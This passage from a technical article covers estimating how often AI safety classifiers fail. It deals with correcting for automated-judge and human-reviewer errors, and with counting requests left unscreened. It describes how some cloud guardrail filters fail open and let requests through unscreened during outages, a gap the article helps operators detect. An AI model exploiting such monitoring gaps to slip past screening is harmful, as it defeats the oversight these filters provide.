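When failures are rare, even a small change in the false alarm rate *f* matters. Suppose the operator correctly estimated *f* at 0.1%, but it then rose to 0.15% because users started asking about a new topic. The corrected failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.156%, even though the classifier is working as before.

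The judge's error rates can also depend on which cases are in the sample. Dobi and colleagues warn that risky, widely viewed content may be harder to label. If it is, a validation set assembled for convenience gives the wrong *r* and *f* for an estimate based on views. They draw the human-labelled cases from the same probability sample as the judge's cases and weight them the same way. An analyst should estimate separate rates for allowed and blocked requests, because the judge is used to detect misses among allowed requests and false positives among blocked ones.

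### When Pinterest leaves the rate uncorrected

A correction removes bias but adds variance, sometimes enough to make the estimate less accurate overall. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

Pinterest normally reports the measured rate without correcting it. It applies the correction when the estimated *f* exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. The one-tenth cutoff is sensible for a judge that detects 90% of violations. If a tenth of the items it flags are false alarms, they offset the violations it misses, and the measured rate is about right. With fewer false alarms, the measured rate is too low, but by no more than 10%.

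The rule is hard to apply to very rare events. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the operator has to show that *f* is below 0.01%. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 human-labelled correct verdicts with no false alarms. A human-labelled sample of that size would contain about 30 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 37% without a judge.

If *r* and *f* are stable, an uncorrected rate can still show changes over time, but it understates them. In the earlier example, doubling the failure rate would raise the measured rate by only 47%, from 0.19% to 0.28%, while doubling the judge's false alarm rate would raise it by 53%. Pinterest therefore treats sudden increases as suspect. When one triggers an alert, the team reruns the judge on the same items and has experts check the reported violations that affect the estimate most.

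### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating *r* or *f*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Write a label as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

mean judge label on the large sample + mean of (human label − judge label) on the small sample.

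The first part averages *q* and the second averages *θ* − *q*, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic. Using failures collected from earlier incidents instead would bias it.

To find its variance, let *n* be the number of human-labelled cases. The first part contributes *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*. In the second, the difference between the labels is 0 when human and judge agree and either 1 or −1 when they disagree. Its square is therefore 1 exactly when they disagree. If they disagree with probability

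*d* = (1 − *θ*)*f* + *θ*(1 − *r*),

the variance of one difference is *d* − (*θ* − *q*)², and the variance of the whole estimate is

*q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + [*d* − (*θ* − *q*)²]/*n*.

An estimate from human labels alone has a variance of *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*, so even unlimited judge labels reduce the variance only if *d* − (*θ* − *q*)² is less than *θ*(1 − *θ*). When all the rates are small, the squared terms are negligible and the condition becomes *d* < *θ*, which means the judge and the human must disagree less often than the classifier fails.

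When the failure rate is 0.1%, a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% disagrees with human labels on 0.11% of cases, so the estimate is slightly worse than it would be without the judge. If the false alarm rate is 0.5%, the variance is five times that of human labels alone. A sample of 1,000 then contains, on average, one failure and five false alarms. Each false alarm moves the correction by as much as a real failure does, so the false alarms add far more noise than the judge removes.

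### Giving the judge less weight

The remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight, *λ*:

mean human label + *λ* × (mean judge label on the large sample − mean judge label on the small sample).

With *λ* = 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with *λ* = 0 the judge drops out. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two judge means have the same expected value. The variance is

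*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n* + *λ*²*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*N* + 1/*n*) − 2*λθ*(*r* − *q*)/*n*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *λ* to zero gives the best weight:

*λ*\* = [*N*/(*N* + *n*)] × *θ*(*r* − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)].

For rare failures and a large *N*, the best weight is approximately the share of the judge's reported failures that are real. It is 47% for a judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 15% at 0.5% and about 1% at 7%, so a poor judge gets almost no weight. The best weight can't give the estimate a higher variance than a weight of zero would, so the judge can no longer make the estimate worse, at least when the human sample is large enough to determine the weight well.

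Chen and colleagues prove that, as the samples grow, the best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from these data. The ordinary version has the next lowest variance, and Rogan-Gladen has the highest. They also tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with human labels for a tenth of each. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the weighted version, 35 to 44 for the ordinary version, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%.

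Those comparisons had true rates near 50%, and the simulations used rates from 10% to 90%. The variance formulas can also be applied to a true rate of 0.1%. Without a judge, an analyst needs 16,000 human labels to estimate that rate with a margin of error of half its value. The table shows how many human labels are needed with a judge, assuming it has a detection rate of 90% and can provide unlimited labels. The last column covers a method in which people review selected cases.

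| False alarm rate | Measured rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | Prediction-powered, best *λ* | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 3,800 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 22,000 | 18,000 | 9,200 | 1,900 |
| 0.5% | 0.59% | 101,000 | 81,000 | 14,000 | 2,300 |
| 7% | 7.1% | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 16,000 | 4,900 |

The weight stops the automated labels from making the estimate worse, but they improve it little when their false alarm rate is 0.5% or more. The smaller numbers also rely on a bell-curve approximation that is poor when the sample contains only a few failures. If a human-labelled sample of 1,000 contains no failures, the estimated weight and failure rate are both zero, and the usual interval has zero width, like the Wald interval.

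### Targeted human review

In a random sample, nearly all the human labels go to cases the judge did not report, even though most failures are among the few it did. Analysts can instead treat the reported cases as a stratum and sample it more heavily, as the previous section did with risk scores. The judge's output then determines only the sizes of the two strata, and human labels are used to estimate the failure rate in each. The last column of the table uses Neyman allocation to divide the human labels between the strata. Even a judge with a false alarm rate of 7% reduces the number of human labels from 16,000 to 4,900, because reviewing a false alarm takes a little time but no longer adds noise to the estimate.

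The same idea works within prediction-powered inference. Chen and colleagues sketch a version that uses inverse-probability weighting, which lets each case have its own probability of human review. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) groups cases by the judge's confidence and collects more human labels in the groups where the labels are most uncertain.

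In the running example, a judge with a false alarm rate of 0.1% flags 1,042 allowed requests. People could read all of them in about nine hours, at thirty seconds each. They would find 45 real misses. Combined with the 450 correct blocks, these give a lower bound of 9.1% on the miss rate, compared with a true rate of 10%.

The remaining five misses are among the roughly 996,000 requests that the judge did not report. To show that there are fewer than 50 such misses, people would have to read about 60,000 of those requests without finding one. The table doesn't show this problem. Of the 2,300 labels it lists, about 1,900 go to unreported cases, and those 1,900 will usually contain no failures. By the rule of three, the failures that the judge overlooked could then still amount to 0.16% of all cases, which is more than the entire failure rate.

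### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the operator only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit, *α*. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test assumes that the classifier fails at a rate of *α* or more, and certifies it only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. If a classifier's failure rate is above the limit, the test is meant to certify it no more than 5% of the time.

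The test first translates the limit into a limit on the judge's reports. If the true failure rate is exactly *α*, the judge reports failures at a rate of

*α*′ = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*α*.

It then lowers this to allow for chance, including errors in the estimates of *r* and *f*. The classifier passes if the measured rate is below

*α*′ − 1.645 × √(*α*′(1 − *α*′)/*N* + *α*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *α*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀).

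In their main setting, the limit is 25%, people label 100 cases and the judge labels 10,000. Suppose people find 20 failures, and the judge reports 18 of them but also wrongly reports eight of the other 80 cases as failures. The estimated *r* is then 90% and *f* is 10%, so *α*′ is 30%. The square root is 3.1 percentage points, so the critical value is 25.0%. The judge would report failures at that rate if the true failure rate were 18.7%, so a classifier's true failure rate must be well below the 25% limit for it to have a good chance of passing.

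If the judge's rates were known, the classifier could pass with a true failure rate of up to about 24%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between testing with known and estimated judge rates the oracle gap. A test using only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below about 18% in the sample, so the judge makes only a small difference here. In their experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the judge-based test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good, but worse when it was poor. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did better than both, but none matched a test with known judge rates.

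At a limit of 0.1%, the same formula can become useless. Suppose the judge has a false alarm rate of 0.5% and people have labelled 1,000 correct verdicts. The standard error from the false alarm term alone is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000), or 0.22 percentage points, which is more than twice the limit. With a detection rate of 90%, *α*′ is 0.59% and the critical value is about 0.22%. A classifier that never fails would have a measured failure rate of 0.5%, all of it false alarms, so it would not pass.

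People would have to label about 17,000 correct verdicts to give a perfect classifier even a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, 3,000 human labels with no failures would be enough to certify it. For a classifier close to the limit, Feng's test beats human labels under the same condition as Rogan-Gladen. If the judge's detection rate is 90%, its false alarm rate must be below about 72% of the classifier's failure rate.

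The test can also be too lenient. The paper's abstract describes a finite-sample guarantee against wrong certification, but the theorem adds to the 5% a remainder that shrinks only as the numbers of judge labels and human-labelled cases of each kind grow. With one human-labelled failure, that remainder may be large. If the judge detects that failure, the estimated *r* is 100% and its estimated uncertainty is zero. If the true detection rate is 50% and false alarms are negligible, the test could then certify a classifier that fails almost 0.2% of the time, nearly twice the limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future remedy.

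### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

Shen and colleagues try to estimate the failure rate, *θ*, more precisely by combining a small human-labelled sample with cases labelled only by the judge. The judge reports a fraction *r* of failures and wrongly reports a fraction *f* of non-failures. A human-labelled case can therefore be a reported failure, a missed failure, a false alarm or a non-failure that the judge correctly leaves unreported, with probabilities *θr*, *θ*(1 − *r*), (1 − *θ*)*f* and (1 − *θ*)(1 − *f*) respectively. In each case labelled only by the judge, the probability of a reported failure is *q* = *θr* + (1 − *θ*)*f*. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of *θ*, *r* and *f* that make all the observed counts most probable. In large samples, this is as precise as prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

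Shen and colleagues add the constraint that *r* and *f* must each fall within a 75% credible interval computed from the human-labelled cases. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior assumption, which here is that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The constraint reduces variance by preventing a small sample from producing implausible judge rates, but it adds bias when an interval excludes the true rate.

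In tests on toxic comments and chatbot safety, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference. A version that estimates separate rates for each level of judge confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. The systems under evaluation were a very small language model and Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, so their failure rates were probably much higher than 0.1%.

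Their theory explains why low rates are harder. Small, equal errors in the assumed judge rates *r* and *f* produce biases in the ratio *θ* to 1 − *θ*. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an error in *f* therefore causes 999 times as much bias as an equal error in *r*. It is also hard to estimate *f* precisely when false alarms are rare. One false alarm among 1,000 correct verdicts gives an equal-tailed interval for *f* of about 0.06% to 0.36%. If the measured rate is 0.19%, this interval is consistent with any failure rate from zero to about 0.14%.

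The theory covers only constraints fixed in advance, but in practice the method uses the same human labels to set the constraints and fit the model. Shen and colleagues report that this works well in their experiments, though they have not proved that it works in general.

### Choosing among the methods

All of these methods treat human labels as correct, although reviewers also make mistakes. They differ in what they assume about the judge and in how they use the human labels:

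| Method | Main assumption | Human labels needed | Behaviour at low failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge's *r* and *f* are the same in the human-labelled cases and the traffic | Both kinds of case, mostly correct verdicts; failures may come from elsewhere | Very sensitive to *f*; can give negative estimates |
| Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | The human-labelled cases are a random sample of the traffic | More than without a judge, unless disagreement is rarer than failure | Unbiased, but false alarms dominate the variance |
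| Prediction-powered, best *λ* | Same, with enough failures to estimate the weight | Never more than without a judge in large samples | Little gain from a poor judge; breaks down if the sample contains no failures |
| Targeted review | Every case has a known, nonzero chance of human review | Fewest in the examples above | Precise for reported failures, weak for those the judge overlooked |
| Feng's certification test | Same as Rogan-Gladen, and a bell-curve approximation | Enough correct verdicts to make the error in *f* much smaller than the limit | May reject a perfect classifier; can be lenient if *r* rests on very few failures |
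| Constrained likelihood | The intervals for *r* and *f* contain the true values | A random sample; gains are largest when it is small | An error in *f* causes nearly all the bias |

If the judge disagrees with people less often than the classifier fails, prediction-powered inference with the best weight is a good default, and the analyst can repeat it with fresh human labels as the traffic changes. Few judges will be that accurate at the failure rates in the running example. A less accurate judge is more useful for choosing which requests people read than for supplying labels. The analyst can then report the failures that people confirm among those the judge flags, and give a separate upper limit, based only on human labels, for failures in the rest of the traffic.

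## Mistakes and disagreement among human reviewers

The corrections in the previous section treat human labels as the truth, but a reviewer, like a judge, has a detection rate *r* and a false alarm rate *f*. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1% of requests and the reviewer's false alarm rate is 1%. In 100,000 requests, there are 100 failures, and the reviewer wrongly reports 999 of the other 99,900 requests as failures. That is about ten false reports for each real failure, even if the reviewer catches all 100 failures.

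### Majority votes

A common remedy is to have three people label each case and go with the majority. Pinterest validates its language-model judge against votes of this kind, according to Dobi and colleagues. If reviewers make mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of the three raise a false alarm on the same case is

3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³.

If each reviewer has a false alarm rate of 1%, the majority's rate is 0.03%, so the 999 false reports fall to about 30. Replacing *f* with *r* gives the majority's detection rate, which is 78% if each reviewer catches 70% of failures.

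Voting makes detection worse if each reviewer misses more than half of the failures. If each reviewer catches 40% of them, a majority vote catches only 35%. The experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) show the same pattern. Combining more judgments lowered the miss rate in almost every condition, but not in one where 10% of the cases were positive and individual labellers missed more than half of the positives.

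The bigger problem is that reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Reviewers work from the same policy and often had the same training, so they can misread a rule in the same way. Suppose half of each reviewer's false alarms come from requests that all the reviewers misread. The majority's false alarm rate is then 0.51% instead of 0.03%, or about five false reports for each real failure. Hiring more reviewers can't bring the rate below 0.5%.

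Misses also tend to fall on the same items. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same images twice. In one type of image, they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as expected by chance (12.8% against 6.8%). Some targets are harder to see, probably for a second reviewer as well.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists later studies that found the effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

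Experts at work, who have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known answers, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. They raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

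The 30% miss rate is based on 15 missed cancers out of 50, so its exact confidence interval is wide, from 18% to 45%. The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. At least seven of the 15 missed cancers were visible, because all six radiologists found them in the laboratory.

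Airport screeners show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested screeners on five sets of X-rayed bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better on the fourth set and that some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

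Reviewers who regularly see common violations may still miss rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

All of this evidence comes from images, but people who check a classifier's verdicts often read text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. That result doesn't show whether rarity caused the misses. The labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* varied how common positive cases were. As positive cases became rarer, labellers missed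 a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

Researchers have proposed several causes of missed targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, based on a test of 60 people at prevalences of 10% and 50%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get into the habit of answering "absent" before they have finished looking. An undo button would help with these premature answers, but probably not with other misses.

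*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts people's tendency to miss rare cases with their tendency to widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real threat for a week might start reporting rude messages as threats. An operator therefore can't assume that reviewers' errors on a rare class are all misses.

If reviewers catch only 70% of failures, an estimate based on their labels will be 30% too low before accounting for false alarms, however large the sample. They must also read more requests to put an upper limit on the misses the judge overlooked: about 85,000 at a detection rate of 70%, compared with the 60,000 in the previous section.

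### Seeding the queue with known cases

An operator can mix cases with known answers into the review queue to make failures seem less rare and to measure how many the reviewers catch. Many countries require airports to do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, notifies the screener immediately if they spot it, and keeps a score. Screeners whose monthly score is too low have to take remedial training.

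*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeding improves detection. Students searched for letters among similar shapes, and seeded trials ended with feedback that showed them the target. In the eye-tracking experiment, students found 75.6% of the unseeded targets when the block included seeded trials and 68.0% when it did not, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for two kinds of target. When all the seeded trials contained one kind, detection of the other did not improve.

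Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier series of experiments tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read every scan.

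Seeding is useful for measurement even if it doesn't improve detection. If a reviewer catches 75 of 100 seeded failures, the exact interval for their detection rate is 65% to 83%, and the operator can use that rate in the correction formulas for judges. But the seeds must resemble the failures reviewers are looking for. Seeds taken from past incidents are failures that somebody recognised, so they are probably easier to catch than average and make the reviewer's detection rate look too high.

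The measured rate also applies only while seeding continues. In the running example, misses make up 0.005% of allowed requests. If 1% of the queue is seeded failures, reviewers see 200 seeded failures for every real miss, and may well be more alert than they would be without seeding.

### Hiding the classifier's verdict

A reviewer who knows that the classifier blocked a request may look for a reason to agree. Mammography has a similar problem. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of the share of cancers radiologists missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rereading an old scan knows about the later diagnosis.

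Suppose reviewers check the 950 blocked requests in the running example and wrongly agree with the classifier on 10% of the 500 legitimate ones. They would label 50 legitimate requests as prohibited, which would raise the estimated precision from 47% to 53%. If they also wrongly agreed with the classifier on some allowed requests, they would overlook prohibited requests that it failed to block. Both errors make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

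The operator should mix blocked requests with allowed ones in the review queue. A separate queue would show reviewers which requests were blocked, even with the verdict and score removed from their screens. Once mixed in, the blocked requests also act somewhat like seeds, because nearly half of them are prohibited.

### Slips, borderline cases and unclear rules

Two reviewers can disagree for reasons that call for different remedies. Suppose a policy prohibits threats of violence. One reviewer might read "I'll kill you" and accidentally press the wrong button. Both might understand the rule but disagree about whether a borderline message such as "you'll regret this" is a threat. Or one character might threaten another in a story, and the policy doesn't specify whether fiction counts.

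Asking the same reviewers to label some cases again after a delay helps to distinguish slips, borderline cases and unclear rules. Slips mostly disappear the second time. Borderline cases still divide reviewers, and some reviewers reverse their own earlier answers. When a rule is unclear, each reviewer tends to be consistent but interprets the rule differently from the others, so the disagreements are concentrated on one topic.

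In adjudication, a more senior reviewer decides the disputed cases. This works well for slips. If two independent reviewers each have a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1%, they disagree on about 2% of cases. A perfect adjudicator would raise the combined detection rate to 91% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%. Both rates are better than a majority vote of three reviewers would give, and adjudication takes less labelling. But only about one disputed case in 48 is a real failure, so the adjudicator, like the reviewers, is looking for something rare. Cases that both reviewers got wrong never reach the adjudicator, so the operator should send some undisputed cases as well.

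Evaluators need a rule for how to count borderline cases. Pinterest's experts usually find that the judge's false alarms are content that comes close to violating the policy. Dobi and colleagues count these as measurement errors because the metric is meant to follow the written policy strictly, even though users may still find the content unpleasant.

If the rule is unclear, an adjudicator who picks an answer is making policy. Someone with the authority to settle the rule should do so, and reviewers should then relabel the earlier cases it affects. Until then, reviewers should label such cases "undecidable", and the operator can report the rate as a range. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 allowed requests and find five misses and 20 undecidable cases. The share of misses is 0.05% if none of the 20 are misses and 0.25% if all are. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to between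 0.02% and 0.37%. In this example, the undecidable cases affect the estimate more than the misses that everyone agrees on.

### What agreement statistics leave out

Operators often vouch for their labels by reporting how often two reviewers agree. Raw agreement is the share of cases that both label the same way. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

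Expected agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each reported failures at their usual rate but at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table gives both statistics for pairs of equally accurate reviewers, whose errors are independent except in the last row.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Failures in sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
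|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.04 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.17% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 1% | 50% | 78.0% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 1%, half from shared misreadings | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.51 |

Raw agreement is almost the same whether reviewers catch 70% of failures or none, because nearly all the verdicts they review are correct. Kappa falls to zero for two reviewers who catch none, but it can't distinguish reviewers who catch 70% from more cautious ones who catch 30%. It also rises from 0.04 to 0.52 when the same reviewers label a sample in which half the cases are failures. Shared misreadings raise kappa almost as much, without making the reviewers more accurate.

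Small samples also make disagreement hard to measure precisely. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used a language model to judge whether chatbot answers were accurate, and compared its judgments with human labels on 100 examples. Agreement was 95% to 96%, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. For 96 agreements in 100, the Wilson interval is 90% to 98%, so the true disagreement rate could be from 2% to 10%.

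Together, the two statistics imply an expected agreement of about 50%, which means that accurate and inaccurate answers were about equally common in the sample. The check is reasonable when answers are split that evenly, but it would be almost useless for a failure rate of 0.1%. About 90% of samples of 100 would contain no failures, and in those samples a judge that never reported a failure would agree with a perfect reviewer every time.

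### Estimating reviewer error without known answers

Latent-class models estimate reviewers' error rates from the pattern of their agreements when nobody knows the right answers. "Latent" refers to the true class of each case, which the model treats as unknown. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It gives each reviewer their own detection and false alarm rates and finds them by repeating two steps:

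1. Starting from something like the majority vote, estimate the failure rate and each reviewer's error rates as if the current labels were right.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a failure, and feed these probabilities back into the first step as partial labels.

The process stops when the numbers barely change from one round to the next. If 0.1% of cases are real failures, and each reviewer detects 70% of them and wrongly reports 1% of the other cases, then a case that all three reviewers report has a 99.7% chance of being a real failure. The chance is 60% if two report it and 0.6% if only one does. A majority vote would count a case as a failure whether two or three reviewers reported it.

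Estimating both the failure rate and the reviewers' error rates from their labels on a single population takes at least three reviewers. Two reviewers can produce four combinations of labels, which give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns (the failure rate and two error rates per reviewer). Three reviewers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two reviewers are enough if they label two populations with different failure rates and each reviewer's error rates are the same in both. This gives six frequencies for six unknowns.

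In the running example, 47% of blocked requests are prohibited and almost none of the allowed ones are. This large difference in prevalence is an advantage in a pair of populations, but the low-prevalence effect implies that reviewers who work through the two groups separately will have different error rates in each. Mixing the groups in one queue removes that cause of different error rates, although the prohibited requests that got past the classifier may still be harder for people to recognise.

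Both methods assume that reviewers' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. In the earlier example, half of all false alarms come from shared misreadings, and the model cannot distinguish a case that everyone misread from a real failure that everyone caught. Given enough data from three such reviewers, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.58% when the true rate is 0.1%, and a detection rate of 97% when the true rate is 70%. More elaborate versions allow for some dependence, but they require more reviewers or further assumptions.

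Simulating reviewer error can help an operator see how much assumptions about it matter. In the master's thesis *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, Leipus (2026) modelled a platform where both the classifier and the human moderators make mistakes. Sampling that targeted suspicious items made the prevalence estimates much less variable, but could bias them when the classifier's error rates or thresholds suited a prevalence other than the true one.

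If every reviewer overlooks a failure, no model can recover it from their labels, because those labels are identical to the ones for a correct verdict. Seeded cases can reveal such failures if the person creating them knows about that kind of failure.

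## Counting requests that receive no verdict

Reviewers can check only the verdicts the classifier returns. In the running example, 2,000 requests received no verdict, and the operator has to decide how to count them. Depending on that decision, the miss rate for the same classifier can be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

### Forms of non-response

A request can reach the time limit without a usable verdict for five reasons:

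| Form | What the surrounding system receives | Count as non-response? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing before the time limit, even if a verdict arrives later | Yes |
| Server error | An error code, because the classifier's service has failed or lacks capacity | Yes |
| Rate limit | An error code, because the operator has sent more requests than its quota allows | Yes |
| Unparseable output | A reply that is empty, cut short or in the wrong format | Yes |
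| Refusal | A statement from a language model serving as classifier that it will not judge the request | Yes, whatever the system then does |

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns code 503 when its service lacks capacity and 429 when a customer has exceeded a quota. An operator should log the two codes separately, because a larger quota fixes only the 429 errors. Both belong in the numerator, since the request receives no verdict in either case. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 guardrail checks a minute and says that AWS may reject sudden bursts even below that limit. The running example averages 694 requests a minute, so a peak of 2.2 times the average would exceed the limit.

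Some applications also reject requests from users who send too many messages. A request rejected before it reaches the classifier or the language model never needed a verdict, so it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

The time limit is part of the definition because a classifier's non-response rate depends on it. If 99% of requests receive a verdict within one second and 99.8% within two, the rate is 1% with a one-second limit and 0.2% with a two-second limit. The clock should start when the surrounding system sends the request and stop when it receives the verdict. A classifier's own log may leave out the time a request spent in a queue, and it may record a verdict as ordinary even though it arrived too late to be used.

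Operators should count requests rather than attempts, because a retry can succeed after the first attempt fails. AWS recommends retrying after a 503 error, with increasingly long pauses. If 10,000 of a million requests fail on the first attempt, but retries produce a verdict in time for 8,000 of those, then 2,000 requests receive no verdict and the non-response rate is 0.2%.

Refusals are the most debatable entry in the table, because the requests a model declines to judge often look dangerous. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked language models to screen protein sequences for hazards. They describe a refusal as a response to policy that correlates with hazard but is not a finding that the sequence is hazardous. Counting refusals as non-responses preserves that distinction, and the operator can still block the requests.

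A well-formed verdict can still be a non-response. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed 843 of 844 sequences. It rejected the other, a harmless one, on the mistaken grounds that it contained invalid letters. The scoring rule counted this as a false positive, giving a false positive rate of 0.3%, although the model had not found a hazard.

### What providers do when a filter fails

The consequences of a missing verdict depend on whether the system fails open or closed. As of 2026, two large cloud providers offer filters that, according to their documentation, fail open in at least some circumstances.

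When Microsoft's Azure filter is down or too slow, the unfiltered response carries code 200, the ordinary code for success, so a monitor that counts only error codes will miss the failure. Microsoft does not say how long the filter can take before this happens. It advises customers to check each response for an error object in the filter results. An older Microsoft page, *Content filtering*, describes the same behaviour but gives the error field a slightly different name, and a monitor that checks for the wrong name would also miss the failure.

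The other is Google, whose filter is called Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, temporarily unreachable or suffering an internal error. In blocking mode, the platform still reports problems with permissions or quotas. A request also fails if it goes to a region that lacks the customer's screening template. The same product can therefore fail open or closed, depending on the cause. The integration doesn't screen uploaded documents, so an operator who needs verdicts on them has to call Model Armor separately.

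LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and language models, has the opposite default for the same filter. If Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment, LiteLLM blocks the request unless the operator has changed a setting. An operator therefore can't tell whether a system fails open just from knowing which filter it uses.

*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, by the testing-software company Promptfoo, warns that a normal answer with no block signal doesn't prove that screening took place. It advises customers to turn on logging and track skipped or failed screening separately from clean verdicts. Without such a record, the operator will count unscreened requests as allowed, and the non-response rate will appear to be zero.

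### One classifier, three miss rates

In the running example, 500 of the 1,000 prohibited requests and 1,500 of the 999,000 legitimate ones got no verdict. The operator can drop these requests from the table or count them according to what the system did with them:

| Accounting | Miss rate | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judged requests only | 50 / 500 = 10% | 500 / 997,500 = 0.05% |
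| All requests, system fails open | 550 / 1,000 = 55% | 500 / 999,000 = 0.05% |
| All requests, system fails closed | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | 2,000 / 999,000 = 0.20% |

The first row describes how accurate the classifier is when it gives a verdict. That is useful to its developers, but it leaves out the requests that received no verdict. If the system fails open, more than half of the prohibited requests got through, and an operator who reported 10% would understate that share by a factor of more than five.

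When a system fails closed, its miss rate understates how often the classifier fails to recognise prohibited requests. The system stopped 950 prohibited requests, but the classifier recognised only 450 of them. A classifier that never answers would have a miss rate of zero in such a system, because the system would block everything. Failing closed also blocks four times as many legitimate requests as before, and the share of blocks that are correct drops from 47% to 32%. An operator should therefore report the miss rate of a system that fails closed together with the share of legitimate requests it blocks.

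### Worst-case bounds

Let *q* be the share of prohibited requests that get no verdict, and *m* the miss rate among the rest. (In the section on automated judges, *q* stood for something else, the measured rate.) Out of *N* prohibited requests, (1 − *q*)*N* get a verdict, and (1 − *q*)*mN* of these are misses. If a share *a* of the unjudged requests is also allowed, there are another *qaN* misses. Dividing by *N* gives

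miss rate = (1 − *q*)*m* + *qa*.

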